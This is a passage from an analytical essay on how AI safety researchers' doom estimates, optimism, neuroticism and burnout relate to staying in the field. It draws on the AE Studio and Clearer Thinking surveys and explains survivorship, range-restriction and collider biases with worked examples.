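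Job scarcity could also make staying in the field depend on savings or visa status, because fellows with savings can wait longer for a job and those with the right visa can apply in more places. In the extension survey, fellows from outside the US consistently mentioned problems with visas, location or funding. Asking alumni who left whether they had turned down a safety job or had never received an offer would at least distinguish people who no longer wanted to do the work from people who could not find any.

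## How alignment researchers see their field's prospects, and their own temperament

Few researchers have tried to measure how hopeful people working in AI safety feel. The most complete psychological data come from AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research. In early 2024 it surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 people active in effective altruism. The answers are two and a half years old, so they describe the field's mood then rather than today.

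### Who answered, and what they answered

AE Studio recruited nearly all respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. It donated $40 to a charity of the respondent's choice for each grant-funded alignment researcher, and for each EA who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. The donations covered 93 researchers and 164 EAs.

According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, both questionnaires began with background questions and standard psychological scales of personality, moral values, risk-taking, self-control and patience with money. Respondents then rated statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", first for their own view ("I think X") and later for their community's ("I think the community believes X"), so AE Studio could check whether people knew what their colleagues thought.

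*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that most of the alignment researchers surveyed were under 30 and 84% were male. About 40% had been involved for two years or more, and 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation. Some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Redwood Research.

Several readers doubted that the sample represented the field. One gave up partway through the questionnaire because it was so long, and guessed that those who finished were mostly junior people with time to spare. AE Studio had said the form would take 10–15 minutes, but one respondent timed it at 30, including the optional written questions.

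Kai Williams took the survey after seeing it promoted on the Slack workspace of AI Safety Camp, a research programme whose funding was in doubt. Williams was strongly motivated by the $40 donation, but wasn't sure they had done enough alignment research to count. Of the 93 researchers who directed a donation, 37 chose AI Safety Camp.

Cameron Berg replied that only 7 of the 124 participants said they were involved with the camp, and that its public fundraising appeal could explain its popularity. About 80% of the sample had funding for their work, and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Berg added that the main results held when AE Studio filtered the sample in different ways.

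This is a good answer to the objection that the respondents weren't really alignment researchers. It is less reassuring about senior people who were too busy to reply, because filtering can't add people who never took part.

### Off track but hopeful

The researchers generally did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, or that it covered the range of plausible approaches well. But they tended to be hopeful that the field would make significant progress before then, or were at least, in AE Studio's words, "explicitly not pessimistic".

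AE Studio interpreted respondents' doubts about current research as support for pursuing neglected approaches, which is the kind of work it does. It was open about this interest, and the doubts don't depend on its interpretation. But a respondent could think the field was off track because the popular approaches needed more people or more time.

Researchers can be both doubtful and hopeful, because solving alignment is much harder than making significant progress on it. A researcher who saw a 15% chance of a solution in time and an 80% chance of significant progress would disagree with the first statement and agree with the second. "On track" also refers to the field's current course, which can change. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, so they may have thought the field still had time to correct it.

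Neither answer reveals a person's doom estimate. Suppose two researchers both see a 20% chance that the field solves alignment in time, and both think a solution would prevent catastrophe. One thinks AGI without a solution would be catastrophic 10% of the time, and the other 90% of the time. Their doom estimates are

0.8 × 10% = 8% and 0.8 × 90% = 72%,

although both would say that the field is off track.

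These respondents doubted that their field was on course to succeed, yet most of them had funding to work in it, so doubt about the field as a whole evidently does not drive everyone away. It might even give a researcher more reason to stay, if they think that most colleagues are pursuing the wrong approach and that they have a better one. Like the Summit survey, though, this one missed anyone who had already left in despair.

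### Support for slowing down

More than 60% of the researchers agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". A reader pointed out that this statement combines two proposals. Someone who wants a slowdown but opposes a full pause would presumably agree, so the figure probably overstates support for a pause alone. Berg replied that AE Studio mainly wanted to know whether researchers found the current pace of progress acceptable, and that the wording was good enough for that.

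Williams found about 55% support for a slowdown among researchers who had published a paper and about 75% among those who had not. If each group was roughly half of the sample, the gap is about 2.4 standard errors, so chance is not a very likely explanation. Established researchers may have more faith in technical solutions, or people who most want a slowdown may spend their time on advocacy and publish less. Either way, the overall level of support depends on the share of respondents who had not published.

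Although the respondents wanted AI development to slow down, they generally disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of advancing capabilities should not be done". They may have thought, as AE Studio suggests, that capabilities were advancing so fast that alignment research would hardly add to the pace. Two respondents complained that the questions on this subject were unclear. Their attitude matters for retention, because a worried researcher who thought alignment research was bringing the danger closer would have a strong reason to quit.

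### Do researchers overestimate each other's gloom?

The researchers predicted that their community would be less hopeful about significant progress than their own answers showed. They also predicted that the community would expect AGI within five years and would see capabilities research and alignment research as incompatible, but the sample leaned the other way on both.

AE Studio compares these mistakes to the false-consensus effect, but that term usually refers to people assuming that others share their views. The result on hope is closer to pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view and wrongly think that most others don't.

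Researchers could easily overestimate how pessimistic their community is if pessimists write more. If 60 hopeful researchers each published one post a year and 40 pessimists each published three, two-thirds of the posts (120 of 180) would be pessimistic, although most of the researchers would be hopeful. Bensinger noticed in his 2021 survey that people with high doom estimates left more substantive comments, which fits this explanation. In their written answers to AE Studio, some researchers also described the community as small, insular and too strongly influenced by a few thought leaders. A newcomer might reasonably mistake those leaders' views for everyone's.

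Rounding could also explain a small gap between predicted and actual views on hope. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, 50 somewhat agree with a hopeful statement, 40 are neutral and 10 somewhat disagree. Their average is 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. A well-informed person asked what the community as a whole believes could fairly choose 3, the nearest whole number. If everyone did so, the predictions would look gloomier than the actual views without anyone having made a mistake. Rounding does not explain the results on timelines and capabilities, where the predictions fell on the opposite side of neutral from the actual views.

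The sample may also have been more hopeful than the community, in which case the respondents could have been right about their colleagues. Comparing AE Studio's other survey with a larger one shows that this is a serious possibility.

The EAs in that survey rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, but predicted that the community would rate AI risk and existential risk in general highest. They gave these risks an average of 3.84 out of 5 and predicted that the community would give them 4.43. A member of the EA Survey team objected, in the comments on the EA Forum version of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, that the EA Survey's much larger samples gave a different result. AI risk and biosecurity were the highest priorities among the more than 500 respondents who worked for EA organisations and the more than 800 who did direct work on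 a cause.

Berg replied that the two surveys had asked different questions. AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, which lets people rate every cause as very promising, while the EA Survey asked how many resources each should get. But Berg said that the EA Survey's priorities were a better guide to action. AE Studio also edited a heading on the EA Forum, changing its description of EAs' views on longtermism from "lukewarm" to "not collectively aligned".

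Part of the disagreement may be due to AE Studio's design. It aimed the EA questionnaire at people outside technical alignment research, because alignment researchers had their own questionnaire. That would exclude many of the EAs who care most about AI risk, as another reader warned. Respondents probably had those EAs in mind when they predicted the views of the whole EA community. Their predictions seem to have been closer to the community's views than their own ratings were.

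No larger survey exists to check alignment researchers' hopes in the same way. The researchers accurately predicted which research directions their colleagues favoured, which lends AE Studio's interpretation some support because it shows they weren't generally ignorant of each other's opinions. They probably overestimated their colleagues' pessimism somewhat, but by how much is unknown.

AE Studio encouraged researchers to take heart from the result and continue the hard work. No one knows whether hearing the result would affect their effort. A fellowship organiser could test this by telling a random half of the fellows what their colleagues actually think, then comparing the two groups' hours and plans some months later.

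### Optimistic leaders

AE Studio also measured general optimism, using statements such as "I see myself as someone who is an optimist". It reported a "pocket of extremely optimistic alignment org leaders" and suggested that good leaders are motivated by a belief that their efforts will pay off.

The result on general optimism does not show that leaders think AI catastrophe is less likely than their staff do. Someone who expects most things in life to go well may still give a doom estimate of 60%.

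Optimists may be more likely to become leaders, since founding an organisation means spending a few years on something that might well fail. Pessimistic founders may also have quit sooner, leaving the optimists to answer the survey. Or leading an organisation may make people more optimistic, because leaders choose the strategy and see it produce results. They also have to encourage staff and persuade funders, and may come to describe themselves as optimists out of habit.

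Personality tends to be fairly stable in adulthood, which makes it more plausible that the optimism came first. A better test would be to measure optimism among new researchers and check which of them are running an organisation five years later.

The gap may also be mostly noise. If 18% of 124 respondents were leaders, there were about 22 of them and 102 others. With groups of this size, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their averages is

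1.96 × √(1/22 + 1/102) ≈ 0.46 standard deviations,

so only a fairly large gap would stand out clearly. A "pocket" within 22 people could be a handful of individuals, and AE Studio noticed it while looking through a great many comparisons. The reader who had abandoned the questionnaire also suspected that some of the leaders ran small, informal organisations. The result is worth following up, but it is much too weak to support advice about whom to put in charge.

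### Above-average neuroticism

Neuroticism is one of the "Big Five" personality traits, along with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. It describes how readily a person feels negative emotions such as anxiety and sadness. People with high scores tend to be more easily upset by stress, but a high score is not a diagnosis of mental illness.

Both the alignment researchers and the EAs scored significantly higher on neuroticism than the general population. They also scored higher on openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, but the gap was largest for neuroticism. AE Studio did not give the size of the gap in its text, and described both groups as only "moderately neurotic". Age might explain some of the gap, because young adults tend to score higher than older people and most of the researchers were under 30. The shortage of women would lower the average score, since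 women tend to score higher than men. A comparison with people of the same age and sex would be more informative.

AE Studio suggests that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to causes like AI safety, and may also make them too cautious to try bold research. The first suggestion is plausible, since someone who worries easily may find it harder to put an argument about extinction out of mind. But the EAs also had high scores, and many of them worked on global health or animal welfare, so the fear that AI will kill everyone can't be the only thing that attracts anxious people to these communities.

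Neuroticism also makes it harder to study how doom estimates relate to coping with the work. Suppose neuroticism has a correlation of 0.3 with doom estimates and 0.4 with reported burnout, and nothing else connects the two. Doom estimates and burnout would then have a correlation of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that high estimates cause burnout. A study that also measured neuroticism could correct for this.

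### What the public data could show

AE Studio released the anonymised answers to both surveys and its analysis code in a public repository called *alignment survey dashboard*. Its write-up mentions no question about p(doom) and no measure of how hard or how effectively people worked. The closest substitutes for a doom estimate are the statements about being on track, making significant progress and slowing AI development. The only substitutes for a measure of effort are personality scores such as conscientiousness and self-control, which describe a person's general habits rather than their work on AI safety.

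A reanalysis could still show whether the more neurotic researchers were less hopeful about progress, and whether the optimistic leaders were also optimistic about alignment. It could also show whether newcomers overestimated their colleagues' pessimism more than people who had been in the field for years. If they did, that would support the idea that people get their impression of the field from its most pessimistic writers.

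There is some evidence that researchers' temperament and opinions are connected. AE Studio trained a simple statistical model that predicted researchers' views on alignment from their psychological scores better than chance. The best predictor of their views on pausing or slowing AI was how much they valued individual liberty. Support for a pause therefore partly reflects political values and isn't simply a measure of fear of AI.

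AE Studio reports that researchers who were less willing to wait for a larger sum of money tended to see more promise in theoretical alignment work (r = 0.19). With 124 respondents, a correlation has to reach about 0.18 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so this one is only just significant. AE Studio offers an explanation for it, but a correlation this small could easily disappear in a second sample.

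Because AE Studio questioned each person only once, the data can't show whether hopeful researchers stayed longer.

### Changes since 2024

No later survey seems to have repeated AE Studio's questions. The closest is a series of online polls in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026), prompted by people's very different intuitions about where the community stands. The plan is to compare the wider community's answers with those of a panel of 14 alignment researchers. One poll statement includes the phrase "research is on track", but it refers to work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) rather than to alignment as a whole.

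Individual cases suggest that opinion has become more divided since AE Studio's survey. In June 2026, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus had founded a nonprofit called Sequent because "alignment is not on track". Most of AE Studio's respondents held the same view in 2024.

Others have become much more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough to keep AI systems under human control, and so saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. If a survey counted departures but not the reasons for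 them, readers could easily mistake his departure for a sign of low morale.

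## Surveys of strain, effectiveness and thoughts of leaving

AE Studio found that alignment researchers score high on neuroticism, but that trait describes their general temperament and doesn't show whether the work wears them down. In 2026 Clearer Thinking, which offers online psychological tests and self-improvement tools, asked about this more directly. Its founder, Spencer Greenberg, described the results on the 80,000 Hours podcast that July.

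The survey covered how much psychological difficulty people had with their work, whether this made them less effective, and whether they had thought about leaving. Greenberg mentioned no question about doom estimates. Clearer Thinking doesn't seem to have published its own write-up, so the figures come from the podcast and the host's written summary in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026).

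### Who answered

Clearer Thinking posted an invitation on the EA Forum for people who worked, or had worked, on high-impact problems such as AI safety, climate change, animal welfare, global health, and biological and nuclear safety. The survey was anonymous and took about five minutes without the optional sections. Clearer Thinking described it as a survey about psychological challenges, which gave people who had struggled a stronger reason to take part.

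The number of people who answered each question varied from 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Rodriguez gives the total as about 80. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 years old, and they had typically worked in their field for less than ten years.

Neither Greenberg nor Rodriguez gives separate figures for AI safety, and these could be quite different from the overall ones. If half the respondents worked on AI, for example, the published burnout figure of 59% could reflect 50% of them and 68% of the others, or the reverse.

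### What they reported

Respondents chose the challenges they faced from a list.

| Challenge | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
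| Fear of death | 22% |

The median respondent chose six challenges, but the nine shares in the table add up to 408%, which means respondents chose an average of about four of these nine. The list therefore probably included others that Greenberg didn't mention.

Just over half (52%) said the challenges hurt their effectiveness or productivity at least moderately, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. With 80 respondents, the 95% margin of error on the second figure is about 11 percentage points either way, even if the sample was representative.

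Most respondents found the work at least somewhat difficult psychologically. Greenberg said that very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression, though he gave no percentages.

The survey may have missed some benefits of the work. A couple of respondents complained that the survey let them report that the work had been hard on their mental health, but not that it had helped. They said hopelessness had been one of their biggest problems and that working on AI safety had largely resolved it.

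### Burnout without hopelessness

Burnout was about twice as common as hopelessness or depression. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is about three standard errors even on the least favourable assumption about how the two groups overlap. Even if everyone who reported hopelessness or depression also reported burnout, 30% of respondents, or about half of those with burnout, reported burnout without hopelessness or depression.

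The share who felt hopeless about the future of the world may be well below 29%. Greenberg's team combined hopelessness and depression in one answer option because the two often occur together. Some people may have chosen it because they were depressed about something else, or because they despaired of ending factory farming.

It therefore seems that people can easily burn out on this work without concluding that it is futile. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the demoralisation hypothesis, in which people decide that doom is nearly certain and lose the will to work.

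But a high doom estimate could exhaust people without making them hopeless. Someone who puts the risk at 40% and thinks their work might help could find it very hard to take a weekend off. One respondent wrote that the need in the world was effectively unlimited, so no amount of work felt like enough. The low rate of hopelessness is almost no evidence of how often this kind of urgency leads to burnout.

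Greenberg's comments on guilt suggest that distress also depends on how tractable people think the problem is. He pointed out that people who believe they can't make any difference may feel no obligation to try, whereas people who think they can help may feel obliged to. If so, of two people who both put the risk at 60%, the one who thinks safety work is useless would be prone to hopelessness and the one who thinks it is useful would be prone to guilt. Guilt was nearly twice as common as hopelessness or depression in the survey, which fits with most respondents believing they could help.

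People who felt hopeless may also have been less likely to answer. Clearer Thinking invited people who had left, but Greenberg didn't say how many of them took part.

### The weight of catastrophic risk

One explanation for the strain is that it is hard to spend every working day thinking about how everyone might die. Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. They said some clients start with a kind of high, then enter a chronic, low-grade state of emergency in which they check the news compulsively and feel that they can't slow down. Over the years the stress can become burnout, and some people begin to feel powerless as they realise how hard the problem is.

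The therapists also described clients whose friends and family think they are alarmist or in a cult. Other clients have fallen out with close friends in the field over whether superintelligent AI is two years away or twenty, or whether it is acceptable to do safety work at a company like OpenAI. A professional disagreement can become much more painful if each person thinks the other may be helping to cause a catastrophe.

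These accounts are useful sources of hypotheses, but they can't show how common the problems are, because therapists mainly see people who have sought help. A therapist could also easily attribute a client's distress to AI when the client would have been anxious in any job.

Some of the hypotheses would be easy to test. If the work gradually wears people down, burnout and hopelessness should be more common among people with eight years' experience than among those with one. Greenberg evidently knows roughly how long respondents have worked in their fields, but he didn't report the results by length of service. Such a comparison would still miss people who had burnt out and left.

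The survey only modestly supports the explanation. Although 54% of respondents reported anxiety or worry, only 22% chose fear of death, which could mean fear for themselves, loved ones or others. When respondents described their challenges in their own words, about 9% mentioned this fear. Conscious fear of extinction doesn't seem to be the main difficulty for most of them, though some worked on causes that don't involve extinction risk.

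There is also some evidence that people feel better once they begin working on the problem. Greenberg and Rodriguez discussed respondents who became less anxious when they started, because they found doing even something small easier to bear than passive dread. If distressed people take up safety work partly for this relief, the effect on entry into the field could be substantial. The relief would also make anxiety among people in the field a poor guide to how anxious they would be outside it.

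The evidence lacks a comparison with people who are equally worried about AI but work on something else. If 54% of safety researchers were anxious but so were 70% of equally worried software engineers, beliefs about AI might be causing the anxiety while safety work reduced it, but a survey of only the researchers would make the work look harmful.

Greenberg also thinks people can become less distressed without changing their view of the risk. Cognitive behavioural therapists sometimes ask anxious clients to weigh the evidence for and against a fear, but Greenberg thinks this doesn't help people who have already studied the evidence and concluded that the danger is real. He recommends acceptance instead, by which he means that they stop mentally fighting the possibility of catastrophe but still work hard to prevent it. Rodriguez said that if she could choose her level of fear, she would make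 it much lower, but not zero.

If this is right, doom estimates should predict strain only loosely, because people cope very differently with the same belief. But this is Greenberg's advice, not a result from the survey. He published a self-help book the day the episode came out, and Rodriguez said that neither of them was an expert on mental health and existential risk.

### The ordinary pressures of insecure work

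Difficulty switching off, imposter syndrome and burnout are common in many competitive jobs. Perhaps AI safety is stressful mainly because the ambitious young people in it work long hours, compare themselves with very able colleagues and don't know where their next contract will come from.

Early-career academics, who have similar jobs, report similar problems. In *Nature*'s international survey of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. The figure in Greenberg's survey was slightly lower, at 45%, even though it also included people who had only considered cutting back.

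A study of 302 Australian PhD students found that 42% often had imposter thoughts, while 60% of Greenberg's respondents reported imposter syndrome. This comparison is harder to interpret because Greenberg's respondents chose from a list, and someone who had such thoughts only occasionally might still have chosen imposter syndrome.

The same problem is worse for anxiety. A meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones) found clinically significant symptoms of anxiety in 17% of PhD students and of depression in 24%. The 17% is more comparable to the "very few" of Greenberg's respondents who seemed to have a clinical disorder than to the 54% who reported "anxiety or worry", so these figures don't show that his respondents' work is three times as distressing. By the closer comparison, they may well have been healthier than the PhD students.

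However, academia is itself notorious for poor mental health, and early-career academics often have low pay and compete for too few permanent posts. AI safety has more money relative to its size. If its workers are just as strained despite better conditions, something else must be adding to their strain, and worry about catastrophic risk is an obvious candidate.

The strength of this objection depends on whether conditions really are better. Many people in AI safety live on short grants or fellowships, and some go from one fellowship to another. A 2025 estimate put the staff of self-described AI safety organisations at about 1,100 full-time equivalents. Organisers of training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable, because many fellowships last only a few months, but they suggest that temporary work is a large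 part of the field. A fellow may have three months before the next application, compared with usually at least a year for a postdoc.

Some fellowships pay well, though, and employees of the large AI companies earn far more than postdocs. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many people in AI safety have stable jobs, and Greenberg didn't say how many of his respondents did.

Even if AI safety researchers and postdocs considered leaving at the same rate, that wouldn't show that the causes were the same. For example, insecure work might lead 50% of postdocs to consider leaving, while in AI safety it might lead 30% to consider it and fear of catastrophe another 20%. The totals would be equal, but two-fifths of the AI safety total would be due to the subject of the work.

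Technology workers are another possible comparison, because they tend to be better paid than academics. Lenny's Newsletter's *How tech workers actually feel about AI in 2026* (2026) describes burnout in its annual survey of tech workers as a record high, though the survey was only in its second year. According to Summify's *Why the tech workforce is quietly splitting in two*, a third-party summary of the episode, 54.7% reported significant burnout, up from 44.7% in 2025. Such summaries can contain errors, so these figures need checking against the original results. If they are right, burnout is about as common among tech workers, most of whom do not work on preventing extinction, as it was among Greenberg's respondents.

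Eyewitness reports don't help much in choosing between the explanations. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* reports a fair amount of burnout, observed first-hand over the summer of 2026 at Constellation, the shared workplace in Berkeley. Fear of AI could cause that, but so could competition for the same jobs among the people there.

A better test would compare people within AI safety who have similar doom estimates but different contracts. If those with permanent posts were much less strained than those on three-month fellowships, job insecurity would probably be an important cause of the strain. If they were just as strained, better contracts might not do much for researchers' mental health.

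### When high stakes produce both drive and strain

Believing that the stakes are very high could make people both work harder and feel more anxious. Hard work and anxiety would then tend to occur in the same people, even if neither caused the other.

Rodriguez's experience fits this. She was excited when she first became convinced that existential risks were real, because she felt she had learned something important and had a chance to help. The therapists she spoke to said this reaction is common. Rodriguez said much of her motivation now comes from fear, including the fear of disappointing people, and that she finds it very hard to rest without feeling guilty.

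Greenberg, borrowing a phrase from a podcast guest, called self-criticism of this kind "dirty fuel". He thinks it often gets high achievers to work, but that it does them a lot of psychological harm and sometimes stops working after a while. One respondent described alternating between working as hard as possible and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating".

This kind of cycle would make effort hard to measure. Someone who works 70 hours a week for six weeks and then 20 hours a week for six weeks averages 45. A researcher who surveyed them during the first six weeks would conclude that anxiety made them very productive, and one who surveyed them during the next six would conclude that it had nearly stopped them working.

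The finding that 52% felt less effective also doesn't show that caring so much about the problem reduced their output overall. For example, someone who would do 30 hours of useful work a week if she thought AI was fairly safe might be capable of 55 because she is worried, but manage only 45 because she is exhausted. She could truthfully say that the strain hurt her productivity, although she still does 15 hours more than she would without the worry.

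A common cause can also hide the effect of strain on retention. The following invented figures are for 200 people in the field, half of whom think the stakes are very high.

| Group | People | Still in the field a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Very high stakes, strained | 60 | 48 (80%) |
| Very high stakes, not strained | 40 | 36 (90%) |
| Lower stakes, strained | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Lower stakes, not strained | 80 | 56 (70%) |

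Among people with the same belief about the stakes, strain lowers retention by ten percentage points. Across all beliefs, however, 75% of strained people stay, compared with 77% of everyone else. The overall difference is small because strained people are more likely to hold the belief that keeps them in the field.

In this example, 60% of people who think the stakes are very high are strained, compared with 20% of the others, but they are also more likely to stay (84% against 68%). Convincing them that the risk is smaller would relieve some of the strain, but more of them would leave. Better rest or therapy could reduce the strain without affecting their reason for coming, but only if strain and commitment are as separate as they are in this example. They may not be for someone whose effort depends on guilt.

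The perceived stakes of someone's work depend not only on their doom estimate but also on how much they think the field can achieve and how much they think they can personally add. Rodriguez said that her guilt comes partly from feeling that she may be one of the few people who can make a difference, though she thinks a few extra hours of her work in a given week won't really decide anything. She could therefore feel less pressure without changing her doom estimate.

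The common cause might be perfectionism and a desire for approval rather than a belief about AI. Rodriguez admitted that she wants people to admire her for working hard, and Greenberg worried that people in the community may compete over who can push themselves the furthest. People with these traits might be driven and exhausted in any demanding field. Attributing the pattern to the importance of the work is more flattering, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of that explanation.

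The common-cause explanation is plausible and fits the fact that people can be strained but still committed. But the direct evidence is mostly anecdotal. Nobody seems to have measured the same AI safety workers' hours, strain and beliefs about the stakes.

### Thinking about leaving and leaving

The 45% figure covers everyone who had at least considered cutting back or leaving, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast that nearly half the workforce will soon leave. It would include a person who reduced their week from 60 hours to 45, as well as someone who spent one bad evening looking at other jobs.

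The figure may also include people who had already cut back or left. Greenberg's phrase "at least considered" suggests that respondents could choose stronger answers, and Clearer Thinking had invited people who no longer did this work. Greenberg didn't say how many had considered cutting back, how many had considered leaving and how many had actually done either.

It is also unclear what period the result covers. If respondents reported whether they had ever considered leaving, those with nine years in the field had far more time to do so than those with one. The total could then be high even if few people were considering it at any given time.

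Thoughts of leaving can still be a useful warning sign, even if they don't reliably predict whether any one person will leave. Suppose 10% of people who have considered leaving do so within a year, compared with 3% of everyone else, so that about 6% of the whole group leaves. Nearly three-quarters of those who leave will have considered it beforehand, but 90% of those who considered it will have stayed.

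These rates are invented, because nobody seems to have followed up with the respondents. The survey was anonymous, so Clearer Thinking would probably find it hard to do so now.

Some people who consider cutting back may stay in the field longer if they do. Greenberg's team asked respondents what advice they would give to someone similar who was about to start. Many recommended a sustainable pace, because they had found that sacrificing everything for the work tended to end in burnout, and sometimes in leaving. They also advised acting on early signs such as poor sleep or falling motivation. A researcher who gives up weekend work because of strain may still be in the field five years later, when a more self-sacrificing colleague has left.

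Thoughts of leaving the field don't always predict who leaves. A fellow whose grant runs out and who gets no job offers may leave without ever having wanted to. Someone else may want to leave but stay because the salary is good, their visa depends on their employer, or nearly all their friends work in the field.

People who have left could explain how much each of these reasons mattered. *Seeking participants for study of AI safety researchers*, a call by a doctoral student in organisational psychology at Boston College, invited current and former researchers to be interviewed about how they find meaning and motivation despite obstacles such as poor work-life balance, lack of feedback and "doomerism". Such interviews could show whether former researchers had come to think the problem was hopeless, had become exhausted while still believing in the work, or had failed to find another job. They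 would depend on people's memories of why they left, though, and someone who has taken a job elsewhere may remember being more pessimistic about the field than they were at the time.

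## What selection, small samples and single-date surveys do to the results

A survey of people who work in AI safety leaves out everyone who has quit, and nearly every study so far has this gap or a similar one. Some studies had few respondents or low response rates, and most asked about beliefs only once. Simple arithmetic shows how badly these problems can distort a measured link between doom estimates and careers.

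### The people who left

In this invented example, 400 people enter the field, half with high doom estimates and half with low ones. Five years later, someone asks everyone still in the field to rate their motivation out of 10.

| Estimate at entry | Entered | Left | Stayed | Average motivation of those who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 100 (50%) | 100 | 8 |
| Low | 200 | 40 (20%) | 160 | 8 |

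The 260 people who remain are equally motivated whatever their estimates, so the survey shows no link between estimates and motivation. But people with high estimates were 30 percentage points more likely to leave. If every leaver would have rated their motivation 3 just before going, and every stayer rated theirs 8, the correlation across all 400 people would be about -0.31, with average motivation of 5.5 for those with high estimates and 7.0 for those with low ones. A survey of only the stayers can't detect that correlation.

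A survey of people who stayed can even show a relationship in the wrong direction. If motivation ranges evenly from 0 to 10 in both groups at the start, and the least motivated people in each group leave, the remaining 100 people with high estimates might score between 5 and 10 and average 7.5. The remaining 160 with low estimates would score between 2 and 10 and average 6. The pessimists would appear more motivated only because they needed more motivation to stay.

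The departures would also lower the field's average estimate. If the high estimates were all 60% and the low ones all 10%, the average would fall from 35% to 29%.

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that this kind of bias arises when both variables under study, or close correlates of them, affect who is in the sample. Here, doom estimates and motivation both affect who remains to answer the survey.

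Researchers can check for this if somebody has counted the people who left. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, studied junior scientists who had narrowly won or narrowly missed a large grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Those who missed were more likely to disappear from the NIH system, but those who remained published more highly cited work than the winners. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

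Rejection may have driven out weaker scientists, but that probably doesn't fully explain why those who missed out did better than the winners. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing winners from the data until the same share of each group remained. They removed winners with many papers but few highly cited ones, which made the remaining winners look better, and the scientists who had missed out still outperformed them.

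In the invented case, the same check gives the opposite result. Removing the 60 least motivated people with low estimates leaves 100 who score between 5 and 10, and closes the gap between the groups. But the check requires knowing how many people with each kind of estimate have left, and no survey of safety researchers seems to have reported those numbers.

### Range restriction

Selection into the field also affects correlations. When everyone in a sample has already passed a filter on one of two variables, the correlation between them weakens, which is called range restriction.

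To see how much it matters, measure doom estimates and motivation in standard deviations of the full population. If the relationship is a straight line, its slope is r, and the variance in motivation that the estimates don't explain is 1 - r². Now keep only people within a narrower range of estimates, with a standard deviation u times the original. The slope and the unexplained variance stay the same, but the explained variance falls from r² to r²u². The new correlation is the slope multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations:

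r' = r·u / √(1 - r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.4 and u = 0.5, this gives 0.2 / √0.88, or about 0.21. The table shows a few other cases.

| Correlation in the full population | After filtering, u = 0.75 | After filtering, u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

Range restriction may have only a fairly mild effect on correlations with doom estimates. The Summit attendees' estimates had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, compared with about 29 for a hypothetical population spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The ratio of the two, u, is about 0.84, which would lower a correlation of 0.4 in that population to 0.34 in the sample.

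Selection on motivation is probably much stronger, and the same formula applies if u refers to motivation. If motivation follows a bell curve and a programme admits only the most motivated quarter of applicants, u is about 0.49. If it admits only the top 5%, u is about 0.37, and a correlation of 0.4 among applicants falls to 0.16 among those admitted. No programme selects purely on motivation, so the actual effect is smaller, but a weak correlation among fellows is compatible with a much stronger one among applicants.

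Researchers can, in principle, correct for range restriction. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard correction, developed by the psychologist Thorndike, which rearranges the formula above to recover r from r'. It assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that people are scattered equally widely around the line at every point. It also requires both standard deviations, which *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* points out few studies report. The right comparison group is also hard to define, because people who apply for a job have already selected themselves. Nobody knows how much motivation varies among everyone who could have entered AI safety, so any correction would rest partly on guesswork.

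### Filters that create a correlation

Filtering on two traits at once can create a correlation that did not exist before. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one lands heads. The coins don't influence each other, but if the bell rings and one coin shows tails, the other must show heads. Among the tosses that ring the bell, the correlation between the coins is -0.5.

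Similarly, people might enter AI safety if they are very worried about AI or fascinated by the technical problems. Take 400 people, with 100 in each combination of worried or not and fascinated or not. Suppose that everyone with at least one of these traits enters the field, and that fascinated people work 50 hours a week while the rest work 40. The 200 worried entrants average 45 hours. The 100 entrants who aren't worried must all be fascinated, so they average 50. An analyst would find that worried researchers work five hours less and might conclude that fear demoralises people, even though worry has no effect on anyone's hours in this example.

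Real filters are less strict, so they distort the correlation much less. If 10% of people with neither trait enter, 20% of those with one and 30% of those with both, the correlation between the traits among entrants is only -0.07. If 40% of those with both enter, the correlation is zero, because each trait doubles the chance of entry regardless of the other. Selection can therefore produce a spurious negative correlation in surveys of safety researchers, but it doesn't have to, and the effect may well be small.

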